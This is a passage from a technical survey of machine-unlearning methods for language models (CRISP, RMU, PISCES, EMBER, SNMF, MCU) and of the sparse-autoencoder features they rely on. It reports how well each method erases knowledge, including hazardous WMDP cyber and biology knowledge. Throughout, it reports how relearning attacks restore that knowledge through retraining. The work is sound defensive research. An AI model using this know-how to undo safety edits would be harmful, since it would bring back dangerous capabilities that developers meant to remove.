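| Model | Version | Erased, choice | Similar, choice | Erased, open | Similar, open | MMLU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Original | 73.3 | 89.2 | 52.3 | 81.9 | 54.2 | – |
| Gemma | RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 7.3 | 46.0 | 50.3 | 56 |
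| Gemma | CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 2.1 | 41.9 | 52.6 | 55 |
| Llama | Original | 84.4 | 92.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 | 65.0 | – |
| Llama | RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 4.2 | 44.9 | 62.2 | 70 |
| Llama | CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 4.8 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 76 |

On similar topics, CRISP lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 18.3 points in Gemma and 15.8 in Llama. RMU lowered it by 16.8 points in Gemma and 14.4 in Llama. The gap between the methods is about 13 questions out of 900 in each model, too small to show that either is more selective.

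The other columns show clearer differences. In Gemma, CRISP removed more of the target than RMU did and kept a higher MMLU score, while harming knowledge of similar topics about as much, so its tradeoff was arguably better. In Llama, RMU did better on all three multiple-choice measures, leading by 14 points on the erased concepts.

### Why CRISP did better in its own tests

These results look very different from those Ashuach and colleagues reported on hazardous biology, where CRISP lowered the models' scores on ordinary biology exams by at most 2.7 points and RMU lowered them by at least 6.5. The choice of retain set probably explains much of the difference. Ashuach and colleagues used general biology as the retain set, so training protected the same kind of knowledge that the exams measured. Suslik and colleagues used 300 sentences from across Wikipedia. When they erased Harry Potter, the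 similar-topic questions were about other fantasy novels, and few of the 300 sentences can have covered those.

The change could hurt CRISP more than RMU because CRISP uses the retain set twice, once to choose features and again in its loss. Suppose a feature responds to fantasy fiction in general. If the retain set contains other fantasy novels, the feature is about equally active on those and on the Harry Potter text, so CRISP doesn't select it. If the retain set is a random sample of Wikipedia, the same feature looks specific to Harry Potter and CRISP suppresses it.

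CRISP's coherence texts may have caused a further problem. For biology, they covered safe topics such as vaccines. Suslik and colleagues followed the same recipe for each new concept, which gave them 20 factual passages about the concept they wanted to erase. When the concept was Harry Potter, one part of the loss preserved the final layer's activations on facts about Harry Potter, while another part was meant to suppress the subject. This could help explain why CRISP removed so much less than RMU in Llama.

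The tuning also differed. Suslik and colleagues list unlearning coefficients from 5 to 50 for CRISP, while the published weight for its unlearning loss was 0.01. They keep the published weights of 0.99 and 0.01 for the other two losses. The two papers seem more likely to use "unlearning coefficient" for different settings, because the range from 5 to 50 includes the published values of another CRISP setting, $\lambda$. Otherwise, Suslik and colleagues weighted unlearning far more heavily than CRISP's developers did.

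The results also depend on which concepts are tested. Most of an ordinary biology exam has little to do with virology, whereas baseball and other sports may share more of a model's features. The original CRISP results therefore show what the method can do when a developer has good retain texts for the knowledge at risk. The newer results better indicate what happens to neighbouring subjects that nobody thought to include in the retain texts.

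### Recognising an answer and writing one

CRISP looks much more thorough on open questions than on multiple choice. In Gemma, accuracy on the erased concepts was 2.1% in the open format and 32.9% in the other. Guessing explains part of this gap. If a model knows a share $p$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{4} .$$

A score of 32.9% corresponds to $p \approx 10.5\%$, about five times the score on open questions. For the original Gemma, the same calculation gives 64.4%, compared with a score of 52.3% on open questions. The edit therefore weakened the model's ability to write an answer more than its ability to recognise one.

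Accuracy on open questions also fell for topics similar to the target. CRISP cut Gemma's accuracy on these questions from 81.9% to 41.9%, and RMU cut it to 46.0%. The drops on multiple-choice questions were less than half as large. Both edited models still wrote coherently and followed instructions on general tasks, with ratings of at least 1.95 out of 2.

Tuning on open questions can also produce a weaker edit. When Suslik and colleagues repeated the search that way for eight of the concepts, the chosen CRISP models scored 58.5% on multiple-choice questions in Gemma and 61.0% in Llama, compared with 28.7% and 38.3% for the models tuned on multiple choice. RMU's scores hardly changed.

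### PISCES on multiple-choice questions

The main comparison omits PISCES because PISCES suppresses what a model writes more than what the model can recognise. An appendix gives the PISCES results for the same eight concepts: Ancient Rome, baseball, cannabis, the culture of Greece, gambling, golf, the Republic of Ireland and uranium.

With settings chosen for multiple choice, the PISCES edit cut accuracy on open questions from 62.0% to 6.5% in Gemma and from 74.5% to 5.3% in Llama. Multiple-choice accuracy fell less, from 74.2% to 60.5% in Gemma and from 86.2% to 51.5% in Llama. Gemma kept 72% of its original multiple-choice accuracy above the 25% guessing level, and Llama kept 43%.

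The edits behind this partial success also lowered Llama's average rating for coherence and following instructions from 1.96 to 1.66. When the researchers chose settings using open questions, which suit PISCES better, the rating recovered to about 1.9. But multiple-choice accuracy was then higher, with Gemma keeping 85% of its original accuracy above guessing and Llama keeping 83%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had measured erasure and relearning only with open questions, so their experiments could not have revealed this. Their finding that PISCES resists relearning therefore concerns a model's ability to write answers. Since WMDP uses multiple choice, PISCES would probably lower a WMDP score much less than CRISP or RMU does.

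Blocking written answers still has some value for preventing misuse, because someone seeking dangerous instructions needs the model to produce them. But a model that still picks the right answer from a list must have kept much of the underlying information, which further training could bring back.

### What retraining restored

In the relearning test, CRISP's accuracy on the erased concepts rose from 32.9% to 55% in Gemma and from 36.9% to 76% in Llama. RMU's rose from 43.4% to 56% in Gemma and from 22.8% to 70% in Llama.

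After retraining, the CRISP models had 62% of the original model's above-chance accuracy in Gemma and 86% in Llama, compared with 64% and 76% for RMU. CRISP's use of SAE features brought no clear gain in durability over RMU, which uses none.

In Llama, CRISP may even be less durable than RMU. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds on five concepts, CRISP averaged 74.2% after relearning and RMU averaged 67.9%, with standard deviations below two points. In Gemma, CRISP averaged 62.6% and RMU averaged 58.9%.

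These percentages are raw accuracies on multiple-choice questions, so they are not directly comparable to the 51.5% and 65.4% that Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported for PISCES, which are shares of the original model's open accuracy. The retraining texts came from the same procedure as in the PISCES study, so some of the recovery here may also be new learning.

The recovery is consistent with the suspicion that CRISP silences features but leaves the signal behind them in the model, weakened or redirected. The study reports only accuracy. Recording those features after retraining would show whether the same ones become active again or the model now reaches the answers another way.

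### Editing the token embeddings

A token embedding is the vector a model starts from when it processes a token. PISCES, CRISP and RMU change later layers but not these vectors. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter, that information enters the edited model every time the word appears, and retraining can use it to recover the unlearned knowledge.

EMBER removes it from the embeddings of a small number of tokens. It collects the tokens that appear in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 general sentences, places their embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix, and approximates the matrix as a product:

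$$E^\top \approx ZY .$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a direction that several tokens share. The coefficient $Y_{i,t}$ measures how much of direction $i$ is in the embedding of token $t$. EMBER uses 100 directions for Gemma and 200 for Llama, and for each direction it keeps only the 1% of tokens with the largest coefficients. To find $Z$ and $Y$, the algorithm repeatedly solves for $Y$ with $Z$ fixed, sets the small coefficients to zero, and solves for $Z$ with $Y$ fixed.

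A direction becomes a candidate for removal if its average coefficient is at least twice as large on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the general ones. A language model then describes what the direction's tokens have in common, without knowing the target concept. In a second step, it judges whether this description matches the concept. On average, fewer than two directions per concept pass in Gemma and fewer than three in Llama.

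For the set $F$ of directions that pass, EMBER changes each affected embedding $e_t$ to

$$e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i .$$

With $\delta = 1$, this subtracts exactly the part that the factorisation assigns to the concept. Suppose "Hogwarts" has a coefficient of 4 on the Harry Potter direction and "Harry" has 0.5. Both drop to zero at $\delta = 1$. At $\delta = 10$, they become $-36$ and $-4.5$, so a stronger edit moves "Hogwarts", the token more exclusive to the concept, much further. The experiments used values up to 200, and erasure improved rapidly until about 50.

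Used alone, EMBER lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concepts to 49.4% in Gemma and 45.8% in Llama, with losses of 2.8 and 7.0 points on similar topics. Adding random noise to the same embeddings left accuracy on the erased concepts at 62.2% and 76.9%, and replacing them with the average embedding left it at 62.8% and 69.6%. The chosen directions therefore account for part of the drop, although disturbing those tokens in other ways also lowers accuracy.

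### EMBER combined with other methods

The table shows the results of adding EMBER to RMU and CRISP and tuning the combination. All figures are multiple-choice accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 56 |
| Gemma | RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 47 |
| Gemma | CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 55 |
| Gemma | CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 42 |
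| Llama | RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 70 |
| Llama | RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 47 |
| Llama | CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 76 |
| Llama | CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 79.2 | 52 |

EMBER improved every figure in the table. The gains on similar topics probably arise because the embedding edit does some of the forgetting, which lets the search use a gentler edit to the later layers. This would also explain why the combinations erased less on open questions. In Gemma, accuracy on open questions about the erased concepts rose from 2.1% with CRISP alone to 10.1% with EMBER added. Accuracy on similar topics rose much more, from 41.9% to 69.1%. EMBER also lowered some ratings for coherence and following instructions, but by at most 0.05 out of 2.

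The large drop in relearned accuracy has more than one possible explanation. Suslik and colleagues conclude that embeddings hold knowledge that other methods miss. EMBER might instead make the concept's name unreadable while later layers keep the facts. In one example, after an edit that included EMBER, Gemma could still discuss Prince Harry but asked for more context when a question mentioned Harry Potter. Questions that identify the concept without using any edited token would help distinguish these explanations. As with PISCES, the edit may also resist retraining simply because it is large.

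Suslik and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. EMBER edits the tokens that appear in English text, so the concept may remain accessible in other languages. It also leaves the unembedding matrix alone, because even small changes there badly damaged the model's writing. Some models, including Gemma, use the same vectors for input and output, and the untouched output copy could help someone restore the embeddings.

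The damage to ordinary language seems confined to a few words. EMBER changed at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose. But it described a musical style when asked to define romance, and got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Some of the damage comes from the other edits, since incoherent answers also clustered around concept-specific words in models without EMBER.

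### Matrix factorisation instead of an SAE

The study's most durable result in Llama came from pairing EMBER with an edit to the MLP layers based on semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), which doesn't use an SAE. SNMF approximates each layer's neuron activations on the concept and general sentences as a sum of patterns with nonnegative coefficients. Each pattern involves only 1% of the layer's neurons.

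For a pattern $z$ that matches the concept, the method computes the direction in the residual stream that most excites those neurons and the direction that they write:

$$f_{\mathrm{in}} = W_{\mathrm{in}}\,z, \qquad f_{\mathrm{out}} = W_{\mathrm{out}}^\top z .$$

It then removes $f_{\mathrm{in}}$ from the neurons' input weights and $f_{\mathrm{out}}$ from their output weights. This is directional ablation, except that it affects only the neurons in the pattern and can subtract up to ten times the existing component.

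With EMBER, this method scored 29.1% on the erased concepts in Llama, rising to 35% after relearning. That is about half the score for RMU or CRISP alone, and leaves Llama with 17% of its original accuracy above guessing. In Gemma, the score rose from 37.7% to about 44%, slightly higher than the 42% for CRISP with EMBER. This method with EMBER regained the least accuracy in both models, but in Gemma it had also removed less initially.

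SNMF resists relearning even without EMBER. In the runs with five seeds, SNMF alone rose from 45.0% to 54.2% in Llama, while CRISP rose from 32.6% to 74.2%. Suslik and colleagues suggest that locating the relevant weights and editing them directly is inherently more durable than fine-tuning. PISCES also works this way, and its relearning results are consistent with this suggestion. But both methods also make unusually large edits, and no experiment separates the two possible causes.

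The researchers tried SAEs on the embeddings. SAEs normally learn from a huge number of varied activations, but an embedding matrix has only one vector per token. They applied Google's public SAE for the earliest residual stream in Gemma to eight concepts and found matching features for only four. For Harry Potter, EMBER found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Voldemort, while the SAE had features for general themes such as magic and witchcraft.

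Training new SAEs on the embeddings helped with finding features but not much with erasure. These SAEs had matching features for all eight concepts in Gemma and seven in Llama. On the combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, they reached 0.41 in Gemma and 0.25 in Llama, while EMBER reached 0.72 and 0.79. A Llama SAE four times as wide did no better. In Gemma, the new SAE edited 54 tokens and EMBER edited 60, so too few edits alone do not explain the SAE's lower score. Suslik and colleagues conclude that an SAE direction captures only part of what makes a token's embedding specific to the concept.

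The comparison is imperfect because the SAE version used a different rule for choosing features and ablated them instead of subtracting their contributions. It also provides little evidence about SAEs trained on later activations, which offer far more training data.

### Directions that retraining restores first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) gives another account of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. The study ran principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations for forget texts. The first few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

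They then measured how far the activations moved along each component. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models, the share of the change along component $v_k$ that retraining reverses is

$$\frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle} .$$

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along minor components. The pattern was the same for several unlearning losses, including RMU's, and when the researchers trained with LoRA, as CRISP does.

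Their mathematical model predicts that $T$ retraining steps reverse about $1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$ of the change along a component, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along a dominant component, it reverses only about 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance. The formula assumes that weight changes stay small enough for the model being retrained to respond linearly. It also implies that long enough retraining would restore the minor components. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that it would not, because different texts pull minor components in different directions and the pulls cancel out.

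They turned the finding into a method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the average activation's direction and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so training is less likely to change those directions. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be perpendicular to the originals. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of each weight update.

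The test used Deeb and Roger's procedure on small, filtered sets of WMDP questions. The figures below are percentage accuracies on held-out questions.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
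| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Relearning restored almost all the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge that RMU had removed, so the weakness that Suslik and colleagues found on everyday concepts also exists on WMDP topics. The last method in the table kept biology accuracy close to random guessing after relearning and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

CIR accounts for most of the reduction in relearned accuracy. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU lowered relearned accuracy only from 54.6% to 53.9% on cybersecurity and from 49.8% to 48.7% on biology. The size of MCU's extra benefit is also uncertain, because the held-out fifth of each set contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. On cybersecurity, adding sharpness-aware minimisation to MLP Breaking and CIR worked better than adding MCU, holding relearned accuracy to 28.5%. Sharpness-aware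 minimisation looks for weights whose unlearning survives small disturbances. Suslik and colleagues had tried it with RMU and CRISP, where it changed relearned accuracy by only about a percentage point.

A further experiment supports the explanation. Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant components. Relearned accuracy on cybersecurity was then 36.9% or 37.6%, about the same as without MCU, compared with 31.6% when they removed the dominant components.

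Xiao and colleagues tested no SAE method, but their account could apply to CRISP. CRISP's selection rule favours features that are active on many forget tokens, which are likely to contribute a lot to the variation in forget-set activations. SAE training may add to the problem because it penalises total reconstruction error. Describing the directions with the largest variance reduces that error most, while missing the small ones adds little to it. If so, SAE features would tend to steer an edit towards the changes that retraining reverses fastest. Measuring how CRISP's changes divide between dominant and minor components would test this directly.

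## Do the selected features matter? Controls from 2026

When a method such as SSPU or CRISP lowers accuracy on hazardous questions, the cause may be the SAE features or just the fine-tuning around them. Pushing activations on hazardous texts in almost any direction disturbs a model's answers, and RMU does this with a random target. To separate the two causes, researchers repeat the training with the same texts, losses and number of features, but draw the features at random. Any forgetting in the random run can't be due to feature selection.

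Farrell and colleagues ran a version of this control on clamping in 2024. In one of their two models, random features worked about as well as the chosen ones. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* did not include a random-feature run. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, includes one for a method adapted from SSPU.

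### Random directions in a diffusion language model

The audit used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model (one that fills in masked tokens over several passes), with SAEs of 65,536 features at layers 16, 24 and 30. At each layer, the researchers scored every feature by its mean squared activation on cybersecurity texts minus the same quantity on Wikipedia texts. They took the decoder directions of the 64 highest-scoring features and used QR decomposition to make them perpendicular. If $Q_\ell$ holds the resulting directions for layer $\ell$, the training loss is

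$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \|h_{\ell,i}\,Q_\ell\|_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MCQ}} .$$

The first term penalises the part of each activation $h_{\ell,i}$ that lies along the 64 directions, averaged over the token positions $V$. The second trains the model to fill in masked words in retained text. The third keeps the relative probabilities of the answers A to D on MMLU questions close to their original values.

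One kind of random run used 64 features drawn uniformly from the same dictionary, which preserves any special properties of decoder directions but removes the selection. The other used 64 Gaussian directions drawn from the whole 4,096-dimensional activation space, without any SAE. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where lower means more forgetting, and on MMLU, where higher means less damage. All the suppression runs used $\lambda = 0.2$.

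| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.03 | 64.61 |
| None, other losses only | 43.08 | 64.53 |
| Gaussian | 32.36 | 62.19 |
| Random features | 30.23 ± 0.75 | 61.69 ± 0.40 |
| Selected features | 26.82 | 60.34 |

The selected features lowered the hazardous score by 16.2 points, and random features lowered it by 12.8. Random features thus produced 79% of the effect, and selection added the other 3.4 points. Selection also lowered MMLU by a further 1.35 points, about a third of the total MMLU loss. Random features reduced hazardous accuracy by 4.4 points for each MMLU point lost, while selection added a reduction of 2.5 points for each further MMLU point lost.

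This comparison slightly understates the effect of selection, because accuracy has little room to fall below the 25% expected from guessing. Random features left the model 5.2 points above that level, and selection removed most of that gap. The difference is unlikely to be due to which random features were drawn, since three draws had a standard deviation of only 0.75 points. But all these runs used a single training seed, so the variation from training is unknown.

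### Matching the side effects

At the same $\lambda$, selected directions produce both more forgetting and more damage, so part of their advantage could come from a stronger edit. Varying $\lambda$ helps check this. The last two columns of the next table count empty responses when the model wrote its own answers to 100 cybersecurity questions.

| $\lambda$ | Cyber, selected | Cyber, Gaussian | MMLU, selected | MMLU, Gaussian | Empty, selected | Empty, Gaussian |
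|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 38.00 | 38.10 | 63.25 | 63.96 | 28 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 34.17 | 36.64 | 62.74 | 63.36 | 54 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 33.77 | 35.38 | 62.08 | 62.71 | 87 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 26.82 | 32.36 | 60.34 | 62.19 | 91 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 25.36 | 25.87 | 54.10 | 58.22 | 85 | 61 |

Suppressing selected directions at strength 0.05 gives almost the same MMLU score as suppressing Gaussian ones at 0.1. At those strengths, the hazardous score is only 1.2 points lower with selection, and the 95% interval runs from 2.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Gaussian directions at 0.2 beat selected ones at 0.1 on both measures. Selected directions do better under stronger suppression. At 0.2 they lower the hazardous score nearly as much as Gaussian ones at 0.4 and keep 2.1 more points on MMLU, but by then both models are badly damaged and give empty responses to most cybersecurity questions.

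The empty responses may come partly from the third loss, which constrains how probability is divided among the four letters but not how much they receive in total. A model can satisfy this loss while becoming unlikely to write any of the four.

The selected directions also reduced accuracy outside cybersecurity. At $\lambda = 0.2$, accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions was 40.4% with selected directions and 46.1% with Gaussian ones, compared with about 46% for the original model. The features that best distinguished cybersecurity from Wikipedia evidently mattered for other technical subjects too.

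### Features from different stages of writing

A diffusion model's activations change as it fills in a response, so the best features to suppress might change too. To test this, the researchers had the original LLaDA write 32-token responses in 16 passes and saved its state at an early, a middle and a late stage, with 32, 16 and 4 tokens still masked. They then selected features separately at each stage.

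The early and late sets shared only 14–26% of their combined features, depending on the layer. When the researchers resampled the texts but kept the stage fixed, the overlap was 49–54%, so the choice of texts explains only part of the difference.

They then trained three versions of LLaDA on the saved states. The first used the same features at every stage, chosen by average score. The second used the features selected for the current stage, and the third deliberately assigned each stage's features to the wrong stage. If matching features to stages matters, the third version should unlearn less than the second.

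Suppression in these runs was much weaker. The hazardous score started at 43.1% and fell to 42.0% with the shared set, 40.9% with the stage-specific sets, and 41.7% with Gaussian directions. The corresponding MMLU scores were 63.9%, 63.5%, and 63.4%. The correctly matched features lowered the hazardous score by only 0.7 points more than the mismatched ones at one strength and 0.4 points more at another, and both intervals include zero. The features do change during writing, but the experiment gives no clear evidence that following the changes improves unlearning.

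In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the training with three seeds at $\lambda = 0.025$, using slightly different data, and added a fairer Gaussian control. Activations have less energy along Gaussian directions than along selected ones, so the same $\lambda$ initially pushes them less. To compensate, the researchers raised $\lambda$ for this control by 23–34%, depending on the layer.

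| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.02 | 64.61 |
| Selected, same set at every stage | 41.17 ± 0.64 | 63.64 ± 0.21 |
| Selected for each stage | 41.44 ± 0.49 | 63.52 ± 0.23 |
| Random features | 42.52 ± 0.21 | 63.64 ± 0.11 |
| Gaussian | 41.10 ± 0.12 | 63.52 ± 0.16 |
| Gaussian, matched strength | 40.52 ± 0.13 | 63.34 ± 0.05 |

Whether the selected features matter depends on the control. Editing selected features produced 1.35 points more forgetting than editing random features at the same MMLU score, so selection accounts for most of a small effect. But Gaussian directions, which need no SAE, worked just as well as the selected features. RMU and three other unlearning methods stayed within half a point of the original hazardous score, which probably reflects their settings more than the methods themselves.

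The best result for selection came from a new SAE at layer 16 alone. The score on the hazardous questions was 40.2% with selected features at $\lambda = 0.025$, compared with 41.4% for random features and 42.6% for strength-matched Gaussian directions, both at $\lambda = 0.1$. The three MMLU scores were within 0.2 points of each other. However, this was a single exploratory run, done after the researchers had seen earlier results. Also, 72% of the selected version's written answers were valid, compared with at least 84% for the controls.

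The results may be mixed partly because the method selects features by their activations but suppresses the whole component along their directions. CRISP avoids this mismatch, so selection might matter more there. Running CRISP with random features would test this.

### Replacing the dictionary as well

Drawing random features from a trained dictionary tests the feature selection but not the dictionary itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the dictionary by training SAEs with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the encoder directions stayed random. In a third, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

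On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these handicapped SAEs performed almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding single features that identify a concept, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. The third version is less random than it may seem, since a similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to learn. Still, an SAE can score well on these tests without having found the model's own features.

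Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with some directions far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. If SAEs of language models behave similarly, a rare hazardous concept could easily have no feature of its own for a selection rule to find.

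The results suggest a stronger control for unlearning, in which researchers select features by the usual rule from an SAE whose directions are random and frozen. The results don't show that this would work as well as a normal SAE. If it did, the benefit would come from picking directions by their activity, much as SRMU picks coordinates.

### Features that depend on the random seed

SAE training starts from random values, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own.

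On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 8–10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). In Gemma-2 2B, with dictionaries of the same size, 56–68% were stable and 0.5–4% unstable, depending on the layer. These figures are much more encouraging than the 1–4% match that Borobia and colleagues found between SAEs of Gemma 3 1B. But the two studies trained different SAEs on different models, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

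Removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction also damaged it far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly compensates for unstable features firing less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features tended to mention letter patterns, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while those of stable features more often had to do with phrases and meanings.

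The unstable features had some structure as a group. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the group's main directions in one run captured the group in another run almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably. They also found the plane, but learned different directions within it from run to run.

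The result of editing single features may therefore depend on which SAE a developer has. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that PISCES works poorly when no feature matches the concept, and a second SAE for the same layer might have a better match or none. The risk is probably moderate, since features for whole words and topics are more often stable than those for word fragments. CRISP favors features that fire often, which should also help because stable features fired more than twice as often on average as unstable ones. A developer could reduce the risk further by checking whether the chosen features reappear in another SAE.

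A method that uses a whole subspace depends less on how the SAE divides it into features. If two runs find different directions that span the same plane, the projections in SSPU's loss are identical. But the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 came from groups of over a thousand features, and smaller selections may not behave the same way.

The LLaDA audit gives some reason for doubt. When its researchers resampled the texts used for selection, two sets of 64 features typically shared about two thirds of their members, and their subspaces overlapped by about the same fraction. The features that differed therefore pointed in largely new directions instead of spanning the same subspace. The experiment changed the texts but not the SAE, so it does not contradict the GPT-2 results, but it shows that a selection is not reproducible just because it uses a small subspace.

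Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. No one seems to have used such a dictionary for unlearning yet.

### Larger dictionaries

Another way to get more specific features is to train a larger SAE. The study by Hatua and colleagues, from November 2026, varied the dictionary from about 4,000 to 64,000 features. For each fictional author, they chose the 50 to 500 features whose average activation was most elevated on texts about that author, and turned those features down with a hook. Their measure of selectivity is

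$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\mathrm{retain}} + \epsilon} ,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the increase in prediction loss on the forget or retain texts and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A value of 1 means that the hook harms both equally. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Dictionary | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
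| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries made the hook much more selective in the two largest models but not in GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues attribute this to cleaner separation between features for the forget and retain texts, which is consistent with the falling overlap in GPT-2 Large. Their explanation fits Llama less well, because the overlap among its most author-specific features rose slightly as the dictionary grew from 4K to 16K, while selectivity rose from 3.08 to 4.35.

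A higher ratio can also come with more damage. In Llama, the hook raised median perplexity on retained text by 3.0 with the smallest dictionary and by 23.8 with the largest. The ratio still improved because the increase on the forget texts grew by a larger factor, from 8.2 to 132.7. To show that larger dictionaries give a better trade-off, the researchers would need to compare hooks that produce the same amount of forgetting. For the GPT-2 models, they also weakened the sparsity penalty as the dictionary grew, so differences in the results may not be due to size alone.

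These results all concern hooks, so their relevance to weight edits is an inference. A larger dictionary could offer CRISP and SSPU better features to choose from, although selection gave only a modest advantage in the LLaDA audit, where the dictionaries were already as large as the largest ones here.

### Training an SAE to separate the target

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that the trouble begins with what SAEs learn to do. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, and concept $j$ contributes an average squared length, or energy, of $E_j$. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction loss is

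$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j) ,$$

where $C_j$ is the share of concept $j$'s energy that the SAE captures. If the general background of a text has an energy of 300 and the target has an energy of 1, capturing another 1% of the background reduces the loss by 3, while capturing the entire target reduces it by only 1. Training therefore favours the background, even if the target matters a great deal for the model's answers.

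In a small Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues found that the three strongest background directions had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left in the forget texts after they removed the background directions. Removing the strongest directions first is bound to produce some gap, but they report a far smaller gap when they split the same data at random.

Their method, SCALPEL, adds a second goal to SAE training. It rewrites the texts about each target in many ways, including paraphrases and translations into another language and back, but keeps names, dates and other facts unchanged. For a token $i$ from one of these texts, the added loss is

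$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-} .$$

$A_i^+$ grows with the similarity between the token's feature values and those of other tokens about the same target. $A_i^-$ grows with the similarity to tokens from retained texts and Wikipedia. The loss falls when all versions of a target activate the same features and these background texts activate different ones. SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into a block for what the texts share and a block for what is specific to a target, and selects features only from the second.

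A feature's selection score is its average activity on the target divided by its average activity on the background. For the five best features per author, this score averaged about 1.9 with an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with the added loss, and 24.5 with both the added loss and the two blocks. When the researchers tested 50 selections one at a time, those with higher scores generally removed the target with less harm to retained answers. This is good evidence that the choice of features matters, at least for a hook.

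The trade-off between forgetting and retention also improved in tests on fictional authors, using three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. During tuning, the researchers measured the average probability of the correct answer on questions to be kept, minus the average on questions to be forgotten. The best ordinary SAEs scored 0.07, 0.09 and 0.31 in the three models, while SCALPEL scored 0.52 to 0.53 in each, about the same as RMU. The ordinary SAEs had at most 8,192 features, so larger public ones might do better. Using the added loss without the two blocks also gave 0.52 to 0.53, which suggests that raising the selectivity score from 4 to 24.5 brought little further benefit.

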